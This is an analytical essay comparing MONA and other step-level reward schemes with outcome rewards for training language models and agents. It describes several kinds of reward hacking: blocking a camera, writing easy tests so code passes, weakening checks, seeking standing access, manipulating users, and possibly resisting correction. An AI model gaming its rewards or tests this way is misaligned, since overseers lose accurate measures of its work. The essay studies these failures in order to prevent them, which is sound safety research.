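The first theorem covers perfect approval, where $\pi$ is an optimal policy, one that maximizes total reward. In each state, a MONA agent chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. With perfect approval, this sum is the immediate reward plus the highest expected reward afterward. An action that maximizes this sum is optimal by definition, so the MONA agent's policy is optimal too. Training for one step at a time therefore doesn't limit what the agent can achieve if the approval reflects enough foresight.

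Farquhar and colleagues call this an "existence proof." It shows that suitable approval could exist for any task of this kind, but not that anyone could supply it. An overseer whose approval was perfect for Go would have to know how perfect play would turn out from every position. She would have scored Move 37 correctly, but she would have little need for AlphaGo because she could already pick the best moves herself.

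The second theorem requires less. Here $\pi$ is the policy of an expert, who may be far from optimal. The overseer scores each action by the total reward the expert would go on to earn after it. The theorem shows that the resulting MONA agent can expect to earn at least as much as the expert from every state. To see why, suppose the agent makes just one of the expert's choices, picking the highest-scoring action, and the expert makes the rest. The expected total can't fall, because the expert's own choice was one of the options. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, shows that the same holds if the agent makes every choice this way.

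Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a "1-step improvement" over the expert, and imitation as a "0-step" one. The agent looks only one step beyond the expert's policy, but it does so at every step, so small improvements can add up over a long task.

The theorem requires accurate estimates of how well the expert would do, and the overseers in Byrnes's examples don't have them. If an overseer underrates the email to the bolt supplier, the guarantee doesn't apply. The first two drawbacks he describes are therefore compatible with both theorems, because they come from errors in the approval.

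The theorems also concern the reward that the designers wrote down, so if that reward is wrong, perfect approval trains the agent to maximize the wrong reward. In the camera game, an optimal policy for the original reward blocks the camera, so approval based on that policy would have taught the agent to block it too. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by basing approval on a policy that does the intended task without blocking the camera.

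### The difference between 0.7 and 0.9

Suppose an expert can make any of three moves at some point in a task. She alternates between two familiar ones, which lead to final scores of 0.5 and 0.7 when she finishes the task. The third move would surprise her. It leads to only 0.2 if she finishes the task, because she doesn't know how to follow it up, but to 0.9 if someone plays it out well. For simplicity, the agent can't improve on her play after a familiar move.

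| Training method | Move that training favors | Final score |
|---|---|---:|
| Imitation of the expert | Each familiar move half the time | 0.6 |
| MONA with the expert's value estimates | The better familiar move | 0.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The surprising move | 0.9 |
| MONA with perfect approval | The surprising move | 0.9 |

MONA beats imitation because it always picks the better of the expert's two habits. It reaches only 0.7 because the expert rates the surprising move on the assumption that she will finish herself. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover both the move and how to follow it up correctly, because it uses the final score to train every step.

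Now suppose the 0.9 is mismeasured and the surprising move is really worth 0.1, perhaps because it damages the instrument that produces the score. Ordinary reinforcement learning still favors the move, since the measured score is the same, so the agent ends up with a true score of 0.1. With MONA, the agent still gets 0.7, because the expert can't see how the surprising move would lead to anything better and scores it 0.2 in either case. MONA's true score is therefore 0.2 lower than ordinary reinforcement learning's when the move is brilliant, and 0.6 higher when it is a trick.

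Which training method is better then depends on how often a surprising high score is false. If the probability is $q$, ordinary reinforcement learning gives an average true score of

$$0.9(1-q)+0.1q=0.9-0.8q.$$

This is higher than 0.7 as long as $q$ is below 25%. If a false score could hide real harm, worth −10 instead of 0.1, ordinary reinforcement learning would be better only for $q$ below about 1.8%. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say the choice depends on how much people could gain and lose from novel strategies and on how likely training is to find helpful and harmful ones. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

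The expert might also learn to follow up the surprising move, perhaps because the agent explains it to her. Her estimate for the move would then rise from 0.2 toward 0.9, and MONA would come to favor it. Fan Hui's months with AlphaGo changed his view of Move 37 in roughly this way. MONA's protection remains as long as the expert's estimate rises because she understands the move.

Designers could try to get the same improvement without her by letting the newly trained agent finish the task, recording its scores and using them as the approval for another round of training. Repeating this is a standard way to find an optimal policy, so the approval for the surprising move would eventually reach 0.9. But it would also reach 0.9 if the score were false, because nobody has to understand where the score comes from.

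### Does the model only imitate its teacher?

One forum commenter argued that pure process-based feedback is probably fairly safe but can't compete, because it trains a model to imitate its teacher. Another replied that imitating a teacher is very different from learning to produce what the teacher likes most. Checking work is usually easier than producing it, so a model trained on a teacher's judgments could surpass the teacher, and in principle might far exceed human intelligence.

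The reply seems right about imitation. In the example above, imitation gives 0.6 and MONA gives 0.7, although both learn from the same expert. MONA does better only because the expert is better at judging the two familiar moves than at choosing between them.

The improvement can be much larger when good work is hard to produce but easy to recognize. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of her attempts, but always recognizes a correct solution when she sees one. A model that is only as good as she is can make ten independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

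$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 97\%.$$

If training then reinforces the attempts she picks, the model can become much better than she is. But if she can't recognize a correct solution, her choice among the ten attempts is no better than chance and the success rate stays at 30%. With moves like Move 37, her choice may be worse than chance, because she prefers the alternatives.

The commenter who worried about competitiveness was right that the teacher limits the model, but wrong that the model can't surpass her. The limit is what she can recognize as good, which is usually more than she can do herself. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post thought that, on tasks where good ideas are obvious once someone has them, MONA might match the best models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The reader thought it might fall short where judging an idea is hard but still easier than having it, and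 considered it worthless where judging is even harder than having ideas, because the overseer would get no useful help from the model.

A model can also surpass people using only ideas that people could have had. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may work at a speed and scale that people can't match, which could make new strategies possible. For instance, a person may be able to judge a proposal to read all 40,000 papers on a subject, even though she could never carry it out. The model could also invent a strategy and explain to people why it would work. It would have to give up only the strategies that it can't explain to the overseer's satisfaction.

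### Tasks with exact checks and tasks with no results

A model would probably give up the most capability in areas where a reliable test can confirm results that nobody could have predicted. Go is one such area, and mathematics has become another. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to write formal proofs, in which a computer can check every step. It combines language models with reinforcement learning and search methods developed for games. AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, were together the first to reach a medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

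No overseer could usefully forecast the value of each line in a long formal proof, but none needs to. A computer checks whether the lines are valid, and people only have to check that the theorem proved is the one they wanted. A model trained to find proofs that pass the computer's check has little opportunity to game it. Limiting the model to steps that look promising to a mathematician would therefore sacrifice a lot of capability for very little protection.

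Even here, designers could preserve much of the capability by making the steps larger. MONA allows a step's immediate reward to come from an automatic test, so a model could write a whole proof in one step and get its reward from the proof checker. In Karnofsky's version, the model could presumably also consult the checker as it worked, as long as it stayed isolated from people and the internet. Training would then reinforce any line of reasoning that led to a valid proof, however strange it looked. This wouldn't work for designing an airplane, because the useful tests involve suppliers, factories and flights in the outside world. An agent that can act in that world over many steps also has a chance to gain influence or tamper with the tests.

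At the other extreme are tasks whose results arrive too late for outcome-based supervision to use, or never arrive at all. Ought lists forecasts over many years or decades, such as the long-term consequences of vaccines, along with government policy, personal and institutional planning, and research on making AI safe. Even one round of training on the results of 30-year forecasts would take at least 30 years. A government that adopts a policy can observe what happens next, but not what would have happened under a different policy.

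Ought contrasts these tasks with others that give quick feedback, such as keeping people engaged with videos, persuading them in short conversations, and designing new toxic molecules. It argues that if AI learns mainly from results, it will surpass people on the quick tasks first, although society needs more help with the slow ones. Process-based supervision could narrow the gap. If people can break a 30-year forecast into short tasks that each make sense, such as finding past events that seem comparable and checking whether they are, an overseer can judge each one within hours. The safer method would then add to a model's capabilities, because it would produce a useful system where the usual method couldn't.

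Ought doesn't extend this argument to tasks whose results people can measure, because it expects that tuning a whole system on a score will almost always raise that score. How far this expectation has held in practice for step scores and outcome scores is an empirical question.

Judging steps might also help with work whose result has no good score. The forum commenter who defended process-based supervision gave the example of fiction, where an overseer can say which of two ideas for an imaginary world she prefers. If a model makes 40 such decisions while writing a story, she can judge each one. With only one rating of the finished story, the training algorithm would have to work out which decisions had helped. The model could therefore learn faster from judgments of the steps, provided that ideas that look good early on tend to make good stories.

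Developers have alternatives to waiting for long-term results, which weakens the argument that process-based supervision would make a model more capable. They could train a model on forecasts that resolve within weeks and hope that its skill carries over to longer ones. Developers who use process-based supervision must instead hope that the overseer knows what good reasoning about the distant future looks like. She has had almost no feedback on 30-year forecasts either, so she may teach the model her mistakes along with her skills, and the results that could correct those mistakes are decades away.

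## How have step-level rewards fared against outcome rewards in practice?

Results have been mixed, although Ought expected that tuning a whole system on its final score would almost always raise that score. In 2022 and 2023, step scores matched or beat outcome scores at helping language models solve mathematics problems. Developers of reasoning models then turned to rewarding correct final answers. By 2026, researchers were using step scores again, mainly to train agents for long tasks, and often added them to the outcome reward. Very few of these experiments test the safety argument, because the final result usually still affects the credit for early steps.

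### Right answers for the wrong reasons

DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison on a language task. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and reasoning error, the share of *correctly answered* problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

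A model trained only on final answers was asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly answered 12, but in its working it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day." An outcome reward that checks only the final number gives this solution full marks.

In every case below, the model generated 96 solutions to each problem. The final answer was either the most common one or one selected by a reward model.

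| Training | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for correct final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward for correct final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
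| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Imitating human solutions, which the researchers counted as a process-based method, and rewarding correct answers led to similar final-answer error rates. Rewarding answers needed much less human-written text, between one and four tokens per problem instead of hundreds, but it led to more faulty reasoning. The reasoning figures are noisy because raters checked only 200 correctly answered problems per model and often disagreed. For example, the 19.8% reasoning error rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

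The outcome reward model judged individual steps surprisingly well. It learned to predict at each step whether the solution would reach the right answer, yet its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step such as manipulating a user can improve the outcome.

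The model trained on step scores was trained with an early method similar to MONA. At each step it wrote 96 candidates, kept the one the process reward model scored highest, and continued from there. Training treated each step as a separate episode, so no step got credit for what came after it. The scores measured only whether the reasoning was correct so far, whereas MONA's overseer would also judge whether the step was useful.

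Training one step at a time reduced accuracy only slightly here. When each model chose among 96 answers, the final-answer error was 12.9%, against 12.7% for training on the outcome model's scores. When each model gave just one answer, the gap was wider, at 34.4% against 31.2%, but training directly on final answers did no better, at 35.0%. This is some of the best evidence that myopic training can produce a competent language model. It doesn't show that the model is safer, because word problems give a model nothing to tamper with. Uesato and colleagues supported the safety claim by argument instead, saying that an assistant trained on total user satisfaction might steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, whereas one trained on ratings of single actions would gain nothing from doing so.

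### 800,000 judgments

Six months later, OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label each step of solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The labelers produced about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current process reward model rated highly.

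The finished process reward model, built on GPT-4, estimated the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so a single step rated as probably wrong was enough to give the whole solution a low score. For example, a ten-step solution scores about 0.60 if every step is rated 0.95, but about 0.18 if nine steps are rated 0.99 and one is rated 0.2.

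Lightman and colleagues tested the model as a selector. Another model wrote many solutions to each problem and the process reward model picked one. On 500 held-out MATH problems its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. It beat an outcome reward model at every number of candidates, and the gap grew as the candidates increased. On 234 questions from newer exams, which the models couldn't have seen in training, the results with 100 candidates were:

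| Exam | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Most common answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison on smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained the small models on the same solutions, with either step labels or outcome labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The researchers think the two kinds of feedback nearly tied in the earlier DeepMind study because that team had so few step labels. In their own experiments too, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of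 outcome labels.

OpenAI announced that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax," at least in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI hoped this result would encourage other developers to adopt the method. A commenter on the announcement objected that the experiments measured capability and connected it to safety only by analogy.

The objection seems right. The researchers never trained the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning on the step scores, deliberately leaving that for later. The experiment shows that step labels train a better selector of finished solutions, but not what a model would learn over thousands of rounds of training to produce solutions the selector scores highly.

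Early in the labeling, people judged several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had marked positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress. The model hadn't learned to stall, since nobody was training it on those choices, but the pattern suggests that a process that accepts any valid step can easily fail to reach an answer.

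### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers instead

The best-documented turn to outcome rewards came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its first version, R1-Zero, was trained with two simple rules, one rewarding a correct final answer and the other rewarding the right format for the reasoning and answer. According to the later revision of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also learned to check its work and start again after a mistake, though nobody had shown it how.

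DeepSeek had tried process reward models in early development and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models label steps unreliably, and people can't label enough of them.
- A learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking," and retraining it takes computing power and complicates everything else.

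The first reason applies less to agents, whose work divides naturally into steps such as a command or an email. The last applies to any learned judge, whether it scores steps or results, and DeepSeek rejected learned *outcome* models for reasoning tasks on the same grounds. R1 is therefore evidence that fixed rules, where they exist, can work better than learned judges. It is weaker evidence that rewarding results is itself better than rewarding steps.

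The company also found that process reward models were good at choosing among finished solutions, the use Lightman and colleagues tested. It thought their benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation, but added that its failure did not prove the method couldn't work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that step rewards may also have constrained the reasoning too tightly and kept R1 from learning to correct itself. This is plausible if the judge penalizes every wrong line, since a model has to make mistakes to learn to correct them. A judge that rewarded useful attempts would have less of this effect.

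R1's training did include one direct reward for the process. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read, but DeepSeek measured a slight drop in performance.

DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests such as writing, where it had no fixed rule for scoring answers. It added these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to gaming.

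### What a long task hides

A final score becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Suppose each step of a solution has an independent 90% chance of being right, and the result is right only if every step is. With 10 steps, about 35% of attempts succeed, so marking each attempt right or wrong gives the training algorithm a lot of information. With 50 steps, only about 0.5% succeed, so almost every attempt gets the same mark and the algorithm learns very little.

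We can put numbers on this by measuring the average information in each kind of feedback. If $n$ is the number of steps and $h(p)$ is the information in an event of probability $p$ happening or not, a mark on the result carries $h(0.9^n)$ bits. Marking the position of the first error carries

$$h(0.1)\times\frac{1-0.9^{n}}{0.1}$$

bits, because the judge checks one step after another until she finds an error.

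| Steps | Attempts that succeed | Information in a mark on the result | Information in the position of the first error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 35% | 0.93 bits | 3.1 bits |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05 bits | 4.7 bits |

The advantage of step feedback grows from about threefold to a hundredfold. Real tasks are more forgiving because agents can recover from errors, but the direction is the same. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also criticize outcome rewards for giving no credit to the correct early steps of a solution that later goes wrong. They find that process reward models' scores are often noisy, though, so some of the extra information is wrong.

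Step scores came back mainly because they help assign credit to individual steps. In their survey of agents for long tasks, Chen and colleagues call this credit assignment the field's central technical problem. They also report that the best rewards depend on the model. In one broad set of experiments, smaller models benefited from staged rewards, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, frequent rewards.

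*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) shows how researchers typically combine the two kinds of feedback. A judge model looks at an agent's action and the state that immediately follows, and scores the action $m$ times. The reward for that step is

$$o+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}r_i,$$

where $o$ is the outcome of the whole task and the $r_i$ are the judge's separate scores. The same paper cites earlier work, called RLAnything, in which adding step scores to outcome rewards consistently beat outcome rewards alone for agents that use graphical interfaces, play text games or write code.

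This formula includes the final result in every step's reward. In the purchasing example, the reward at step 3 would already include the payoff at step 40, so training would again favor standing access even if it passed no rewards backward in time.

*AttnSR* (November 2026) uses the agent's attention instead of a judge to find the steps that mattered most. Attention weights determine how strongly each earlier piece of text influences a later one, and the method traces them back from the final response. Training then reinforces the most important steps if the attempt ended better than the recent average and penalizes them if it ended worse. On ScienceWorld, a text-based environment, agents trained this way did better at every checkpoint while using 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment.

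That gain in efficiency would apply to gaming as well. If an agent earned a high score by weakening a check twenty steps earlier, a method that finds the steps behind the final response could well identify that step and reinforce it. Better credit assignment helps training reinforce whatever raises the score, while the safety argument for MONA depends on deliberately withholding some of that credit from earlier steps.

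### Step labels computed from results

Even when training cuts off later rewards, the step scores may still depend on the final outcome. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often compute step labels instead. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers mathematics problems that include images, describes the usual method. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75.

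When used to train agents, the same method reintroduces outcome gaming. Suppose the agent that writes tests and then a program to pass them earns full marks in 15 of 16 continuations after easy tests, but in only 9 of 16 after thorough ones. The easy tests get a label of 0.94 and the thorough tests 0.56. A myopic agent trained on these labels will write easy tests, even though no reward from the second step reaches the first. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues rule out such "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes."

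The labels can also be wrong about ordinary work. A capable model may recover from a mistaken step, which then gets a high label because the final answer is right. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) say in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that labels computed from continuations are expensive to produce and can diverge from the correctness of the steps.

Another approach is to train a model to grade solutions. The model reads a finished solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and judges whether the final answer is right. It is rewarded only for judging the final answer correctly. Checking the steps helps it do that, so it learns to check them without human step labels. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on just 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong, did well on ProcessBench, a test of step checking.

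The 2022 result had already suggested this would work, since its outcome reward model ended up agreeing with human judgments of steps. But a grader trained to predict results learns to spot bad steps when they lead to bad results. If gaming leads to good measured results, the same training can teach the grader to approve of it.

Even when the judge scores each step accurately, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards for later steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests a step reward of $\log q$, where $q$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Over a solution, these rewards sum to the logarithm of the product that Lightman and colleagues used. Because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, a model can't raise its total by padding a solution with safe restatements. But the first step's credit still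 includes the rewards for every step after it.

These differences decide which results bear on the safety argument:

| Work | Source of the step scores | How the final result reaches an early step |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, step-trained model | Human labels of finished solutions | Not through later rewards |
| Lightman and colleagues | Human labels, with the correct answer supplied | No reinforcement learning took place |
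| Labels from repeated continuations | Share of continuations that succeed | Inside the step score |
| *OpenClaw-RL* | A judge model that sees the next state | Added to every step's reward |
| *AttnSR* | The agent's own attention | Decides whether a step gains or loses credit |
| MONA | A forecast made without seeing the consequences | It doesn't |

Farquhar and colleagues' experiments are still the main ones that hold the step scores fixed and change only whether later rewards count toward earlier steps. The other results show that step feedback can make training more efficient, which matters for adoption, but most of them weren't meant to test whether it makes gaming or influence-seeking less likely.

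### Scores that don't need the result

*Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (2025) uses something close to a rubric. It organizes criteria in a tree and picks the ones relevant to each step, so it wouldn't judge a search for suppliers and a draft contract by the same criteria. To choose training examples, it looks for steps that are no worse than others on any criterion and better on at least one. An overseer using a myopic method could make better judgments by applying criteria like these to a proposal before anyone carries it out.

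*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) observes that two attempts can earn the same outcome reward even when only one has evidence behind its intermediate work. Its process reward checks an agent's intermediate outputs against the task's conditions and the recorded evidence. For the purchasing agent, this might mean checking that a price in its report appears in a supplier's reply. The check applies to the step that produced the report and doesn't require knowing whether the purchase turned out well.

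Fixed checks don't need a learned judge. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation specifies the kind of input it takes and output it returns, and a program tests whether each step complies. A step that should return a list of prices fails if it returns a paragraph. These checks need no human labels and are much harder to fool than a model's opinion, but they are narrow, since a request for temporary access and a request for standing access could both pass. The same paper notes that the correctness of an agent's action is often not clear-cut, so researchers estimate it from eventual outcomes. The obvious substitute for those outcomes is a forecast by a person or a model, which is the resource-intensive and fallible part of MONA.

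### Which method spreads by itself?

Whether developers adopt process-based supervision depends partly on which habits reinforce themselves. In 2022 Ought described two such patterns, which it called attractors. In one, developers keep tuning whole systems on overall scores, and as the parts lose their separate meanings, it gets harder to return to judging each part individually.

In the other equilibrium, a system of understandable parts defends its own structure. Suppose one part proposes changing some weights to improve a metric, even though the change would make the system harder to understand. Another part rejects the proposal because every part has to keep a job that makes sense on its own. Ought admitted that this equilibrium looked much narrower. It protects only one system at a time, and it assumes a fairly clear line between parts that have their own job and parts that don't.

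Ought thought process-based systems were ahead at the time, because most of the world's software used little machine learning. But it also pointed out that end-to-end training had replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing, and that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps. R1 fits that history. The agent methods of 2026 complicate it by bringing step scores back, but in *OpenClaw-RL* and *AttnSR* the steps serve the overall score, which looks more like the first equilibrium than the second.

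Farquhar and colleagues did not push for rapid adoption either. In early 2025 they advised developers to try more monitoring and better detection of gaming first. They expected this advice to change once important kinds of gaming became impossible to detect or patch, for example if agents could copy themselves widely or actively resist correction. They also saw earlier uses where even a low rate of disguised failure is unacceptable, which might include lending decisions that must not take nationality into account.

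A reader of the MONA blog post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked. Shah declined to speculate publicly about companies' reasons, though he thought he could suggest improvements to any AI laboratory. He said one reason not to use MONA yet was that it often lowers measured reward, while there was little serious gaming to prevent. There is now more serious gaming, as BAITBENCH shows, though nobody has measured how much of it needs several steps.

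MONA's core team has moved on to other work. Shah said that when the project began, even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning was very hard to get working with language models, and he expected it to be easier by 2025. He hoped others would try more realistic tasks.

No large developer seems to have announced that it trains a released model with MONA. Most of the guidance developers have published is about written reasoning, such as the Frontier Model Forum's advice not to train that reasoning to look nice. That guidance doesn't cover whether an early action should get credit for a later result, which is the central choice in MONA.

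Step judgments have the most practical promise in work that has no reliable final test. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In AI research, for example, systems have improved rapidly on tasks with a clear measure of success, but expert reviewers unambiguously rejected whole research papers written by leading agents.

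The gap falls between tasks where outcome rewards work and tasks where they don't, though Kapoor and colleagues don't attribute it to training rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that checking answers against a reference works well for short, definite answers and poorly for long writing. Uesato and colleagues made the same distinction in 2022, when they recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. On open-ended tasks, the alternative to step judgments would be ratings of finished work, which are also fallible, so step judgments might reduce capability only slightly or even improve it.

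Researchers could compare step-level and outcome rewards by training two agents to do the same research work, one on forecasts of how useful each step would be and the other on a model's rating of the finished paper. Experts would then review papers from both agents. These reviews could not be used in training, or the agents would learn to write what the reviewers rate highly.
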